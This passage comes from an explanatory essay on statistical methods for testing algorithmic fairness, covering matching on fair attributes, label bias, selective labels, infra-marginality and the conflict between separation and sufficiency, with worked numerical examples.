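Pan and Zhang's *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* applies the same tests to models that predict who will leave high school, and rarity is a less likely explanation for its results. Their neural network showed DAF between Black and white students only at thresholds below about 0.51. The published error rates imply that the network flagged about 35% of all students at a threshold of 0.50, so the decision was still common. Pan and Zhang recommend that developers document the range of thresholds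 free of bias. But a range based only on significance tests would depend on sample size, and a small study could make almost any threshold look safe.

### Two protected variables at once

The follow-up extends DAF to combinations of groups. DAF is interactive if, among people with the same W, the effect of one protected variable depends on another. Suk and Han tested this on an existing algorithm that recommends which Colombian students should join a programme that pays families who meet certain conditions, using the government's poverty index as the fair attribute.

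The algorithm recommended the programme for 59.4% of girls who were old for their school grade, compared with 73.9% of other girls, 75.3% of older boys and 74.7% of other boys. Among the poorest students, the four groups had similar chances. As the index rose, meaning less poverty, the older girls' chances fell steeply while the other groups' chances stayed fairly stable.

Suk and Han describe this as discrimination, but the algorithm was meant to find the best recommendation for each student. If the programme helps better-off older girls less, its expected benefit could be a legitimate ground for the decision, and matching on poverty alone would not account for it.

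### What belongs in the fair attribute

If W omits a legitimate ground, a fair decision can look unfair. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with a clean payment record and 40% of the rest, whatever their group. Among applicants with the same income, 80% of the reference group and 50% of the focal group have a clean record. An analyst who matches only on income finds approval rates of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%.

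Adding the payment record to W makes this 15-point gap disappear.

If W includes something that isn't a legitimate ground for the decision, an unfair decision can look fair. Suppose an employer promotes 60% of workers who have a high-school diploma and none of the others, although the diploma has nothing to do with how well they do the job. Among equally capable workers, 70% of the reference group and 30% of the focal group have a diploma, so the promotion rates are 42% and 18%, a gap of 24 points. If the analyst adds the diploma to W, both groups have a promotion rate of 60% among workers with a diploma and zero among those without. The DAF disappears even though the employer's rule hasn't changed.

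This second error is included-variable bias. The example resembles *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a diploma for promotion. The Court found that the requirement had little relation to job performance and shut out many Black employees.

Matching on enough variables can make DAF impossible. If a model does not use group and W contains every input it does use, people with the same W always get the same decision. A lender that refused loans to everyone in certain neighbourhoods would pass the test if W included neighbourhood.

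In both numerical examples, adding a variable removed the gap, so the analyst cannot tell from a shrinking gap whether the variable belonged in W. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) makes this point about conditional statistical parity in general. The analyst has to choose the legitimate variables using law or knowledge of the subject, and even those variables may carry the effects of past unfairness.

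When such knowledge is limited, Suk and Han suggest choosing candidates for W by how well they predict, for instance by the change in R². This is risky if the analyst measures how well a variable predicts the decision. In the promotion example, the diploma would rank first because the employer relies on it heavily.

The two school studies show that researchers can reasonably differ over what belongs in the fair attribute. Suk and Han treat poverty as a protected variable, while Pan and Zhang include socioeconomic status in the fair attribute because it strongly predicts dropping out. A model that flagged more poor students than rich ones with equal school results would have DAF by poverty under the first approach, but under the second, matching would remove the difference before the comparison.

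Suk and Han may also have left legitimate grounds out of W in the kindergarten study. They say that schools hold children back for slow academic progress or developmental immaturity, but their fair attribute, W, contains only test results. If boys tend to be less mature than girls with the same scores, some of the DAF by gender could be legitimate. The data include teachers' ratings of self-control and approaches to learning, which an analyst could add to W. But teachers may rate the same behaviour more harshly in boys, and matching on those ratings would then hide the unfairness.

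A similar problem arises when another model supplies the fair attribute. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tests classifiers that moderate online comments, and compares groups only among comments that a separate classifier labels as having negative sentiment. If that classifier wrongly labels harmless comments about one group as negative, that group's comments are no longer comparable with those about other groups.

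### Matching on estimated risk

One way to avoid choosing a list of variables is to give each variable only as much influence as its relation to the outcome justifies. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, do this in three steps:

1. use all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk of the outcome that matters for the decision;
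2. compare decisions between groups among people with the same estimated risk;
3. calculate how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

In the lending example, if the payment record predicts repayment, it would affect the estimated risk and the false gap would disappear. In the promotion example, the diploma would not affect estimated job performance, so the real gap would remain.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon, so the relevant risk is the chance of finding one. The table shows the odds of being frisked relative to those of white pedestrians.

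| Matched on | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded circumstances | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of a weapon | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Controlling for everything made the disparity look small, because the controls included circumstances such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but predicted weapons poorly. Controlling for risk made the disparity larger than the raw one, because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. Their average estimated risk was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians.

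Jung and colleagues tested the method on simulated stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not directly on race. At equal risk, the true odds ratios were 1.6 and 1.7. The regression with all the controls showed almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression's estimates were very close to the true values.

The real data also contained a nonuniform difference. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians at low risk, but less often at high risk.

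Officers may also notice things that they don't record. Jung and colleagues assumed that a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that it could be more common in one group than another. The disparities remained, which is strong evidence that differences in the risk of a weapon don't explain the frisk rates.

Risk adjustment still requires the analyst to judge which outcome justifies the decision and to have a sound record of that outcome. It works well for frisks because their purpose is clear. To study decisions to hold a child back, an analyst would have to choose the relevant outcome, such as later test results or the child's wellbeing.

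### Searching for groups with biased predictions

The tests described so far require the analyst to name the groups in advance. *FairTree*, Rudolf Debelak's adaptation of the Rasch tree, searches for them by checking whether a model's errors (the predicted value minus the recorded outcome) vary with background variables. It can detect bias, where predictions are too high or too low for some people compared with others, and changes in variance, where the errors are more scattered for some people than for others.

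To test for bias by age, for example, the program sorts people from youngest to oldest. It subtracts the overall average error from each person's error and keeps a running total. If errors have nothing to do with age, the total stays fairly close to zero. If the model's predictions are too high for young people, the total climbs through the younger ages and then falls back. The test statistic is the largest absolute value of

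(running total) / (σ√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of people. Values above 1.358 are significant at the 5% level.

Suppose there are 400 people and σ is 0.5. Predictions are on average 0.1 too high for the younger half and 0.1 too low for the older half. The total peaks at 200 × 0.1 = 20 and σ√n is 10, so the statistic is 2.0, which is significant. The peak also shows where to split the sample. The program runs a similar test on squared errors to detect a change in variance, then repeats the search within each part.

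Debelak compared this fluctuation test with a version that repeatedly shuffles people between groups, and with SliceLine, a program for finding groups with large errors. The table gives the share of simulated data sets in which each method flagged a variable. Each data set had 500 people and five background variables, and at most one variable affected the errors.

| True difference in average error | Fluctuation test | Shuffling test | SliceLine, sensitive setting |
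|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.1% | 6.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.2 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 35.0% | 65.6% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 87.8% | 95.8% |

SliceLine found nothing at its default setting and gave many false alarms at its sensitive setting. The fluctuation test clearly performed best, though it had difficulty with small groups. With a difference of 0.25, it detected bias against a minority of 100 people in 91% of data sets, but against a minority of 50 in only 32%.

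The fluctuation test also had trouble telling related variables apart. In one simulation of essay scoring, essays on one topic were scored too low, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The test always detected a problem, but it identified the topic as the source in only 66% of data sets. A school relying on the other results could have looked for gender bias when the problem was the scoring of that topic.

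To test the search on real data, Debelak trained a random forest to predict which people in a census data set earned more than $50,000, and it was right 85.5% of the time. Debelak then added 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25 and added random noise to the predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of the search detected changes by age and working hours, and neither flagged a randomly shuffled control variable. Both also detected that the errors varied with education, although Debelak had not altered any predictions based on education.

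The fluctuation test was over a thousand times faster than the shuffling test, but it indicated both bias and a change in variance for both age and hours. The shuffling test correctly indicated only bias for age and only a change in variance for hours. Debelak attributes the difference to the large sample, in which even small deviations are statistically significant.

Another possible reason is that the variance of errors depends on how common the outcome is. If 5% of young people and 30% of older people earn more than $50,000, and a model gives everyone the correct probability for their age group, the errors have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 among young people and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 among older people. *FairTree* treats differences in variance as a form of unfairness, but this one would arise even from perfectly calibrated predictions, so a difference in bias is better evidence of a fault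 in the model.

Grouping ages in advance made the search less accurate. When Debelak sorted people into ten-year bands, the program placed the change at 35 instead of 25, because one band mixed people with and without the added error. SliceLine missed both added faults in the banded data and flagged men instead.

*FairTree* and DAF tests can give different results for the same model. Suppose schools hold back boys more often than girls with the same test results, and a model predicts this accurately. Its errors are the same for both sexes, so *FairTree* finds no bias, but recommendations that follow those predictions have DAF by gender. If a model uses only test results, and those results predict retention differently for boys and girls, its recommendations have no DAF by gender, but *FairTree* can find bias because the model's errors differ between the sexes.

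### From a group to a feature

Both methods can show who is affected, and DAF tests can also show at which values of W, but neither identifies the feature responsible. A DAF test uses only the decision, the fair attribute and the group, so it gives the same result for any two models that make the same decisions. One kindergarten model might penalise children without a home computer, and another might penalise children with many siblings. If these are the same children, the two models have identical DAF.

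A split in *FairTree* is no more specific about the source of unfairness. The background variables in the search need not be inputs to the model, so a split by age does not show that the model uses age. Suk and Han's advice for an algorithm with DAF is also broad, which is to change the statistical model, the procedure or the variables.

Attributions can help find which features cause a difference between groups in the model's predictions. Among children with the same test results, the analyst can compare each feature's average attribution between the groups, using the same baseline for everyone. If the predicted probability of repeating the year is 6 percentage points higher for boys than for girls with the same results, and teachers' ratings of self-control account for 5 of those points, the school should check how teachers give those ratings.

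## Matching on a recorded outcome that may itself be biased

Several of the methods described above match people on a recorded outcome, such as whether they repaid a loan or had a disease. In machine learning, this outcome seems like the natural stand-in for ability. It comes from outside the model, so faults in the model don't affect the matching, and it is usually what the developer wants to predict. A model that predicted it perfectly would also satisfy separation, because people with the same outcome would all have the same score.

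In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) describe a case where such matching works. A company wants to show a job advertisement to programmers, and it knows who has visited a website that programmers use. If male and female programmers are equally likely to visit the site, and so are men and women who don't program, matching people on whether they are programmers removes any gap in visits between men and women.

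But the company knows only who clicked on the advertisement, not who is a programmer. Suppose 20% of men and 5% of women are programmers, and that half of programmers and 10% of other people click. Then 56% of the men who clicked are programmers, but only 21% of the women who clicked are. So matching men and women on clicks leaves a gap in visits to the site, even though the site attracts male and female programmers equally.

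Researchers in testing raised this problem early. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Robert Thorndike's 1971 complaint that discussions of fairness assumed the outcome was perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased. They also cite Hunter and Schmidt's point that grades four years after an entrance exam are only a proxy for ability, so treating them as a cause of the exam scores is wrong.

### Label bias

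Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of arrests. Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are arrested at different rates, especially for minor drug offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate Black people's risk of reoffending.

Suppose 30% of each group commits an offence. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in the focal group and 30% of those in the reference group, and they never arrest an innocent person. In both groups, 80% of offenders and 20% of other people are unemployed, so the groups do not differ in unemployment among people with the same true behaviour. But among people with no arrest on record, 34% of the reference group and 29% of the focal group are unemployed, because more of the reference group's offenders have escaped arrest.

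With these records, a fair model can fail the comparison and an unfair one can pass. A model that labels unemployed people as high risk treats equally law-abiding people alike, but its false positive rate appears to be 34% in the reference group and 29% in the focal group. A model that predicts arrests perfectly makes no errors when checked against either group's records, but it identifies 60% of the focal group's offenders and only 30% of the reference group's. An essay-scoring model that copies a bias shared by its human raters also passes.

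Medical spending is another flawed proxy for illness. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. Suppose Black patients spend 20% less at any level of illness. A Black patient who spends $10,000 is then as sick as a white patient who spends $12,500. If an analyst matched patients on spending, the Black patients would have more diagnoses than the white patients, and the analysis would flag diagnoses. That flag would be useful, but the fault is in the spending outcome, and removing diagnoses from the model would make the unfairness worse.

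Isley and colleagues measured how models inherit label bias, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores by an average of b points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores. The models never received the applicants' gender, only numerical summaries that a language model had produced from their documents. These summaries still revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%.

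To test for bias, the researchers rewrote names, pronouns and other cues so that each application appeared to come from a man or from a woman. The difference in predicted scores closely followed the formula

bias in favour of men = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912,

where 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the gender that the summaries indicated. With b at 2.5, the bias was about 3.9 points, and almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants.

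The −0.67 means that the model favoured women when the scores were unaltered. Isley and colleagues suggest that the summaries missed some qualities related to both gender and admission scores, so the model used gender cues in their place. By the formula, a b of about 0.37 would have cancelled this out, so the test would have found no bias in a model trained on biased scores.

Checking a model against the outcome it was trained on can't reveal bias in that outcome. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a firm that selects job candidates by predicting their performance reviews, then checks that the predictions are fair relative to those reviews. If managers underrate some employees, the check has the same bias as the model. Imposing a fairness criterion may not help. In simulated lending data with biased repayment records, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025)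 found that every criterion that used the records failed to correct the bias. Equalising the groups' approval rates corrected it, but only because the simulation had added the bias in a simple way.

Label bias can also harm fairness more than a shortage of data does. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones before training affected fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data, mainly because the models then missed more of the group's true positives.

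### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Sometimes the records are accurate but incomplete. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court doesn't find out what detained defendants would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses both examples to explain selective labels, outcomes that are available only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Medical researchers have long called this verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they choose to test.

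Suppose half the applicants in each group have high incomes, and that people with high incomes repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.6. If the bank lent to everyone, 60% of the people who repaid in each group would have high incomes. Suppose instead that it lends to all the high-income applicants, half the low-income applicants in the reference group, and none of those in the focal group. Among people who repaid, 75% of the reference group and 100% of the focal group have high incomes. The bank's past decisions created this gap, and it will appear whatever model the bank uses next.

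Missing outcomes can also cause label bias. If a hospital records untested patients as healthy, and doctors test one group less often, that group will appear healthier than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-disease prediction, cites earlier work showing that unequal testing can bias training data this way.

One repair is to predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does to estimate disparities in the whole population instead of only among accepted people. Another is to give more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who was selected and can still work if one of the models is wrong.

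These repairs usually assume that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome. The assumption fails if loan officers also relied on something they didn't record, such as an applicant's explanation for a missed payment. Weighting also can't make up for a missing type of applicant if none of them were accepted. In the example, the analyst could double the weight of the reference group's low-income borrowers, but the focal group has none.

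Without such an assumption, the data may give only a range. Suppose a bank lent to 60 of 100 focal-group applicants and 48 repaid, including 36 with high incomes. Of the 40 rejected applicants, 10 had high incomes and 30 did not. If only the 30 without high incomes would have repaid, the share of high incomes among all potential repayers is 36/78, or 46%. If only the 10 with high incomes would have repaid, it is 46/58, or 79%. If the reference group's share is 60%, it falls within this range, so the analyst can't tell which group's share is higher. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for working out what such data can show about a model's accuracy and fairness.

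### The same outcome at different levels of risk

Even complete and accurate outcomes can be too coarse for matching. Suppose an employer's test accepts 90% of people who are very well suited to a job and 60% of those who are barely suited to it, whatever their group. Among suitable people, 70% of the reference group and 30% of the focal group are very well suited. The test then accepts 81% of the reference group's suitable people and 69% of the focal group's. The gap appears because "suitable" combines two levels of ability, and the groups have different proportions of each.

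Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) prove a general version of this in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*. If a test works the same way in two groups whose abilities have the same spread but different averages, it accepts a larger share of suitable people in the higher-scoring group and rejects a larger share of unsuitable people in the lower-scoring one. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, correct errors in the original paper and extend the result to many other distributions of ability.

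Economists call the problem infra-marginality. A decision-maker's standard applies at the margin, to borderline cases, but average results also include people far from the margin. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. If most borrowers in one group have a 95% chance and most in the other have a 75% chance, their repayment rates will differ, although the bank applied one standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make comparisons of success rates misleading in practice. It also developed a test that estimates both each group's distribution of risk and the standard applied to that group.

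Corbett-Davies and Goel show the effect in the COMPAS data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If a court detained everyone whose estimated risk was above 25%, the false positive rate would be much higher for Black defendants. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so poorer predictions don't explain the difference. Making the predictions worse for Black defendants lowered their false positive rate, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when their AUC had fallen to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

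Thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants could also equalise the rates. (The 2018 text reverses these figures, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) But this defence of a single threshold depends on the arrest records. If the records overstate Black defendants' risk, a single threshold on estimated risk is stricter for them in terms of true risk, which would also raise their false positive rate.

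A more detailed outcome doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a feature X affects a numerical outcome:

Y = X + noise.

Within each group, X and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The average of X is 1 in the reference group and 0 in the focal group. Half of the variation in Y within a group comes from X, and both have the same group average, μ_g. Kelley's formula, with X in place of the true score and Y in place of the observed score, therefore gives

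E[X | Y, group g] = 0.5Y + 0.5μ_g.

At every value of Y, the reference group's average X is therefore 0.5 higher. Nobody has been treated unfairly, because people with the same X have the same prospects in both groups. A model that uses X as its score gives everyone the best available prediction, but an analyst who matches on Y will flag the model.

The noise here is everything else that affects the outcome, such as an illness or a lucky break, rather than measurement error, so better records would not remove it. More generally, if X accounts for a share ρ of the variation in Y within each group, matching on Y leaves 1 − ρ of the original gap in X. When an outcome is hard to predict and ρ is 0.1, matching removes only a tenth of the gap.

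Baer and colleagues derive the adjustment that would make a model pass. In this example, it gives reference-group members a score of 2X − 1 and focal-group members 2X. The average score of people with a given Y then equals Y in both groups. But when X = 1, a reference-group member gets a score of 1 and a focal-group member gets 2, even though both have an expected outcome of 1. If the groups also differed in how much X varied, the model would have to add random noise to one group's scores.

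### When the outcome is a common effect

In that example, the groups already differed in X. Matching on the outcome can also create a difference between groups in a feature where there was none. Baer and colleagues describe a loan whose interest rate is unrelated to race, although both affect repayment. Matching on repayment then makes the two related, which is called collider bias.

For example, suppose half of each group pays a high interest rate. The table shows the chance of default.

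| | Low interest rate | High interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 5% | 25% |
| Focal group | 25% | 45% |

Among people who defaulted, 83% of the reference group and 64% of the focal group had a high interest rate. People in the reference group rarely default when their interest rate is low, but other difficulties cause more such defaults in the focal group. Someone looking only at defaulters might conclude that the bank had charged the reference group more.

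The way researchers collect data can have the same effect. In an example from *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), the data on job candidates come mainly from labour union records. If candidates' politics and their success in getting hired both affect their union activity, the records will contain a correlation between politics and success that the employer did not cause.

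Matching on the outcome can hide discrimination too. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) describes a case in which racial bias affects who gets a job, and having a job affects income. If a model predicts employment from income alone, its predictions satisfy separation, because income has the same distribution in every group among people with the same employment status. The hiring discrimination still lowers the focal group's predictions.

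*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that when group membership affects the outcome, a model should not simply try to reproduce that outcome. This is reasonable for an employer who would otherwise continue past discrimination. But a hospital looking for sick patients should count an illness whether or not discrimination helped cause it.

### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

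The best-known dispute over matching on outcomes began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores. Smola and Smola (2026) recount it in *The Pokémon Theorem*. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones, which violates separation. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores satisfied sufficiency, because defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups.

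Both sides could be right, because the two criteria conflict when outcome rates differ, as the first section noted. To see why, let p_g be the share of group g with the outcome, and let f(S) be the chance of the outcome at score S. Under sufficiency, f is the same function in both groups, and its average in group g is p_g. Under separation, the average of f(S) among people with the outcome is the same number, m₁, in both groups, and the average among everyone else is m₀. So in each group,

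p_g = p_g m₁ + (1 − p_g)m₀.

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p_reference − p_focal = (p_reference − p_focal)(m₁ − m₀).

If the outcome rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Because f is a probability, m₁ must then be 1 and m₀ must be 0, so the score predicts everyone's outcome perfectly.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves a similar conflict for any number of groups and outcome categories, if the model sometimes makes the same prediction for people with every possible outcome. Compromises are still possible. For example, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) keeps sufficiency exactly and looks for the decisions that come closest to satisfying separation.

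Suppose a model doesn't use group membership, and its imperfect score satisfies sufficiency even though outcome rates differ between groups. Sufficiency and separation conflict in this case, so the score must violate separation. The features it uses must therefore differ in some way between groups, even among people with the same outcome, so a flag for such a difference is not evidence against the model.

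If the features show no gaps after matching on the outcome, sufficiency fails instead. In both groups, the earlier symptom appears in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. If half the reference group and a tenth of the focal group have the disease, someone with the symptom has a 90% chance of having the disease in the reference group and a 50% chance in the focal group. A model that uses only the symptom gives people with the symptom the same risk estimate in both groups, so it must be wrong for at least one group.

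Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of such checks can certify a model as fair. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every check on the list and still fail another one. But under their theorem, any difference between the groups' data is a potential violation, even one with no bearing on the decision. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a model passing the checks, but it doesn't show that every model is unfair in a way that matters.

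### Equal measurement and equal prediction

Roger Millsap proved a related result about tests in 1997. A test has equal measurement, or measurement invariance, if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in every group. It has equal prediction, which is essentially Cleary's condition, if the same line predicts the later outcome from the test score in every group. When the groups differ in ability, a test of a single ability generally can't have both properties, though it can lack both.

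The earlier test with a reliability of 0.8 and group averages of 60 and 50 shows why. Suppose it measures everyone equally well, and that the later outcome equals a person's true score plus luck. Suppose also that true scores account for half of the variation in the outcome within each group.

| Matched on | Compared | Focal group's difference |
|---|---|---|
| True score | Test score | 0 |
| Test score | Later outcome | 2 points lower |
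| Later outcome | Test score | 5 points lower |

All three rows describe the same fair test. Comparing outcomes at equal test scores makes the test seem to favour the focal group, because it overpredicts that group's outcomes, while comparing test scores at equal outcomes makes it seem biased against the group. So the fact that admission tests overpredict minority students' college grades does not by itself show that the tests favour those students, because measurement error in a fair test could cause some of the overprediction.

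To equalise prediction, the developer would have to lower every focal-group member's score by 2.5 points. A focal-group member who would have scored 60 would then score 57.5, the score at which a reference-group member has the same expected true score of 58. Borsboom and colleagues point out that adding items biased against the lower-scoring group would have this effect, which is a strong reason to define test bias by measurement instead of prediction. They add that prediction depends on which outcome the analyst chooses and when it is measured.

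So a DIF flag and a difference in prediction test for different things. A test may predict unequally across groups even if every item is free of DIF, and equal prediction may be a sign that the items have DIF. Millsap and Meredith (1992) conclude in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that checks based only on observed measures can't in general show whether measurement bias is present.

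### Better outcomes and multiple measures

The simplest remedy for a biased outcome is to replace it with a less biased one. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences, because researchers believe police record violent crime more evenly. But arrests for violent crime are rarer and cover only some of the behaviour a court may care about. An analyst who uses them has to justify both the claim that they are less biased and the change in what the model predicts.

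*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a test that can detect some poor choices of outcome. The test checks whether a model predicts its intended target better than it predicts something it isn't supposed to measure, such as group membership. Failure is a reason to suspect the model, though a model that learned from biased records may still pass.

Isley and colleagues kept the biased scores but changed the features. They had language models rate each application on hundreds of criteria that experts had defined, such as relevant coursework and work experience. Models trained on these ratings produced smaller group disparities and stronger admitted classes than models trained on the general summaries. The method assumes that the criteria cover what matters and that the language model applies them equally to every group. An analyst could test the second assumption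 by checking the ratings for DIF.

If no single outcome is good enough, several imperfect ones may be. Suppose two measures of the same ability are X₁ = T + e₁ and X₂ = T + e₂, and their errors are unrelated to T and to each other. Then

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Var(T).

If two measures each have a variance of 100, their covariance is 80, and their errors are unrelated, then each has a reliability of 0.8 and the analyst can correct for the error. If the errors are related, the correction will be wrong. For example, a shared error that adds 10 to the covariance would make the reliability appear to be 0.9, and the correction would be too small.

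Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, with data from students at 176 colleges. They treated SAT scores and high school grades as measures of one underlying ability, and tested how well each measure worked in different groups and how well that ability predicted college grades. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on SAT mathematics than white students with the same estimated ability. In that comparison, evidence of unequal measurement was significant at the 1% level in 74.5% of cohorts.

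After the researchers allowed for measurement error, nearly a quarter of the significant differences in prediction were no longer significant. Some of those differences may still be real, because such methods give less precise estimates. The results also depend on at least one measure working equally well in every group, which is the same as assuming that there is a fair anchor item. If mathematics is partly a separate skill, the gap on the mathematics test may reflect a difference in that skill rather than a fault in the test.

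To measure reoffending, an analyst might combine arrests, convictions and self-reported offences. Using only arrests and convictions would work poorly, because uneven policing affects both. Self-reports have different errors, so they would add more information than a third official record.

### Causal models and sensitivity analysis

A causal model of how group membership, the features and the recorded outcome affect one another can show which comparisons make sense. Baer and colleagues propose matching people only on the signal, the part of the outcome that the features determine. In the example where Y = X + noise, this means matching on X, which removes the gap of 0.5.

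Matching on estimated risk, as in the New York frisk study, follows the same logic. But analysts have to estimate the signal from recorded outcomes, so label bias affects it too. They must also choose the right causal model, and Baer and colleagues note that the same data usually fit several. Even a correct model doesn't determine which influences are legitimate grounds for a decision. Deciding that takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a fair attribute, with the same risk of included-variable bias.

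Sensitivity analysis estimates how large an error in the records would have to be to change the conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* develops this approach for fairness measures, using causal models of how the errors arose. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software for a related task, fitting regressions when some yes-or-no outcomes are misrecorded.

In the arrest example, the analyst sees that police arrested 9% of the reference group and 18% of the focal group, and that 80% of the people arrested in each group were unemployed. Among people with no arrest, 34% of the reference group and 29% of the focal group were unemployed. To estimate unemployment among people who did not offend, the analyst has to assume a value for the share of offenders the police caught, and also assume that unemployed offenders were no more likely to be caught than others.

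If police caught 60% of the reference group's offenders, for example, then the 9% of the group who were arrested were part of the 15% who offended, and the other 6% were not caught. Removing that 6% from the people with no arrest leaves an unemployment rate of 31% among the rest, though other assumptions would give different results.

| Assumed share of offenders caught (reference, focal) | Unemployed non-offenders, reference group | Unemployed non-offenders, focal group |
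|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 34% | 29% |
| 60%, 60% | 31% | 20% |
| 30%, 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 25%, 60% | 14% | 20% |

The first row treats the records as accurate. The third uses the true rates in the example, and the gap disappears. In the fourth, the gap reverses. If surveys of offending suggested that police caught between 25% and 35% of the reference group's offenders and about 60% of the focal group's, the analyst could not say which group had the higher rate. The analyst therefore should not flag the feature because of the original gap.
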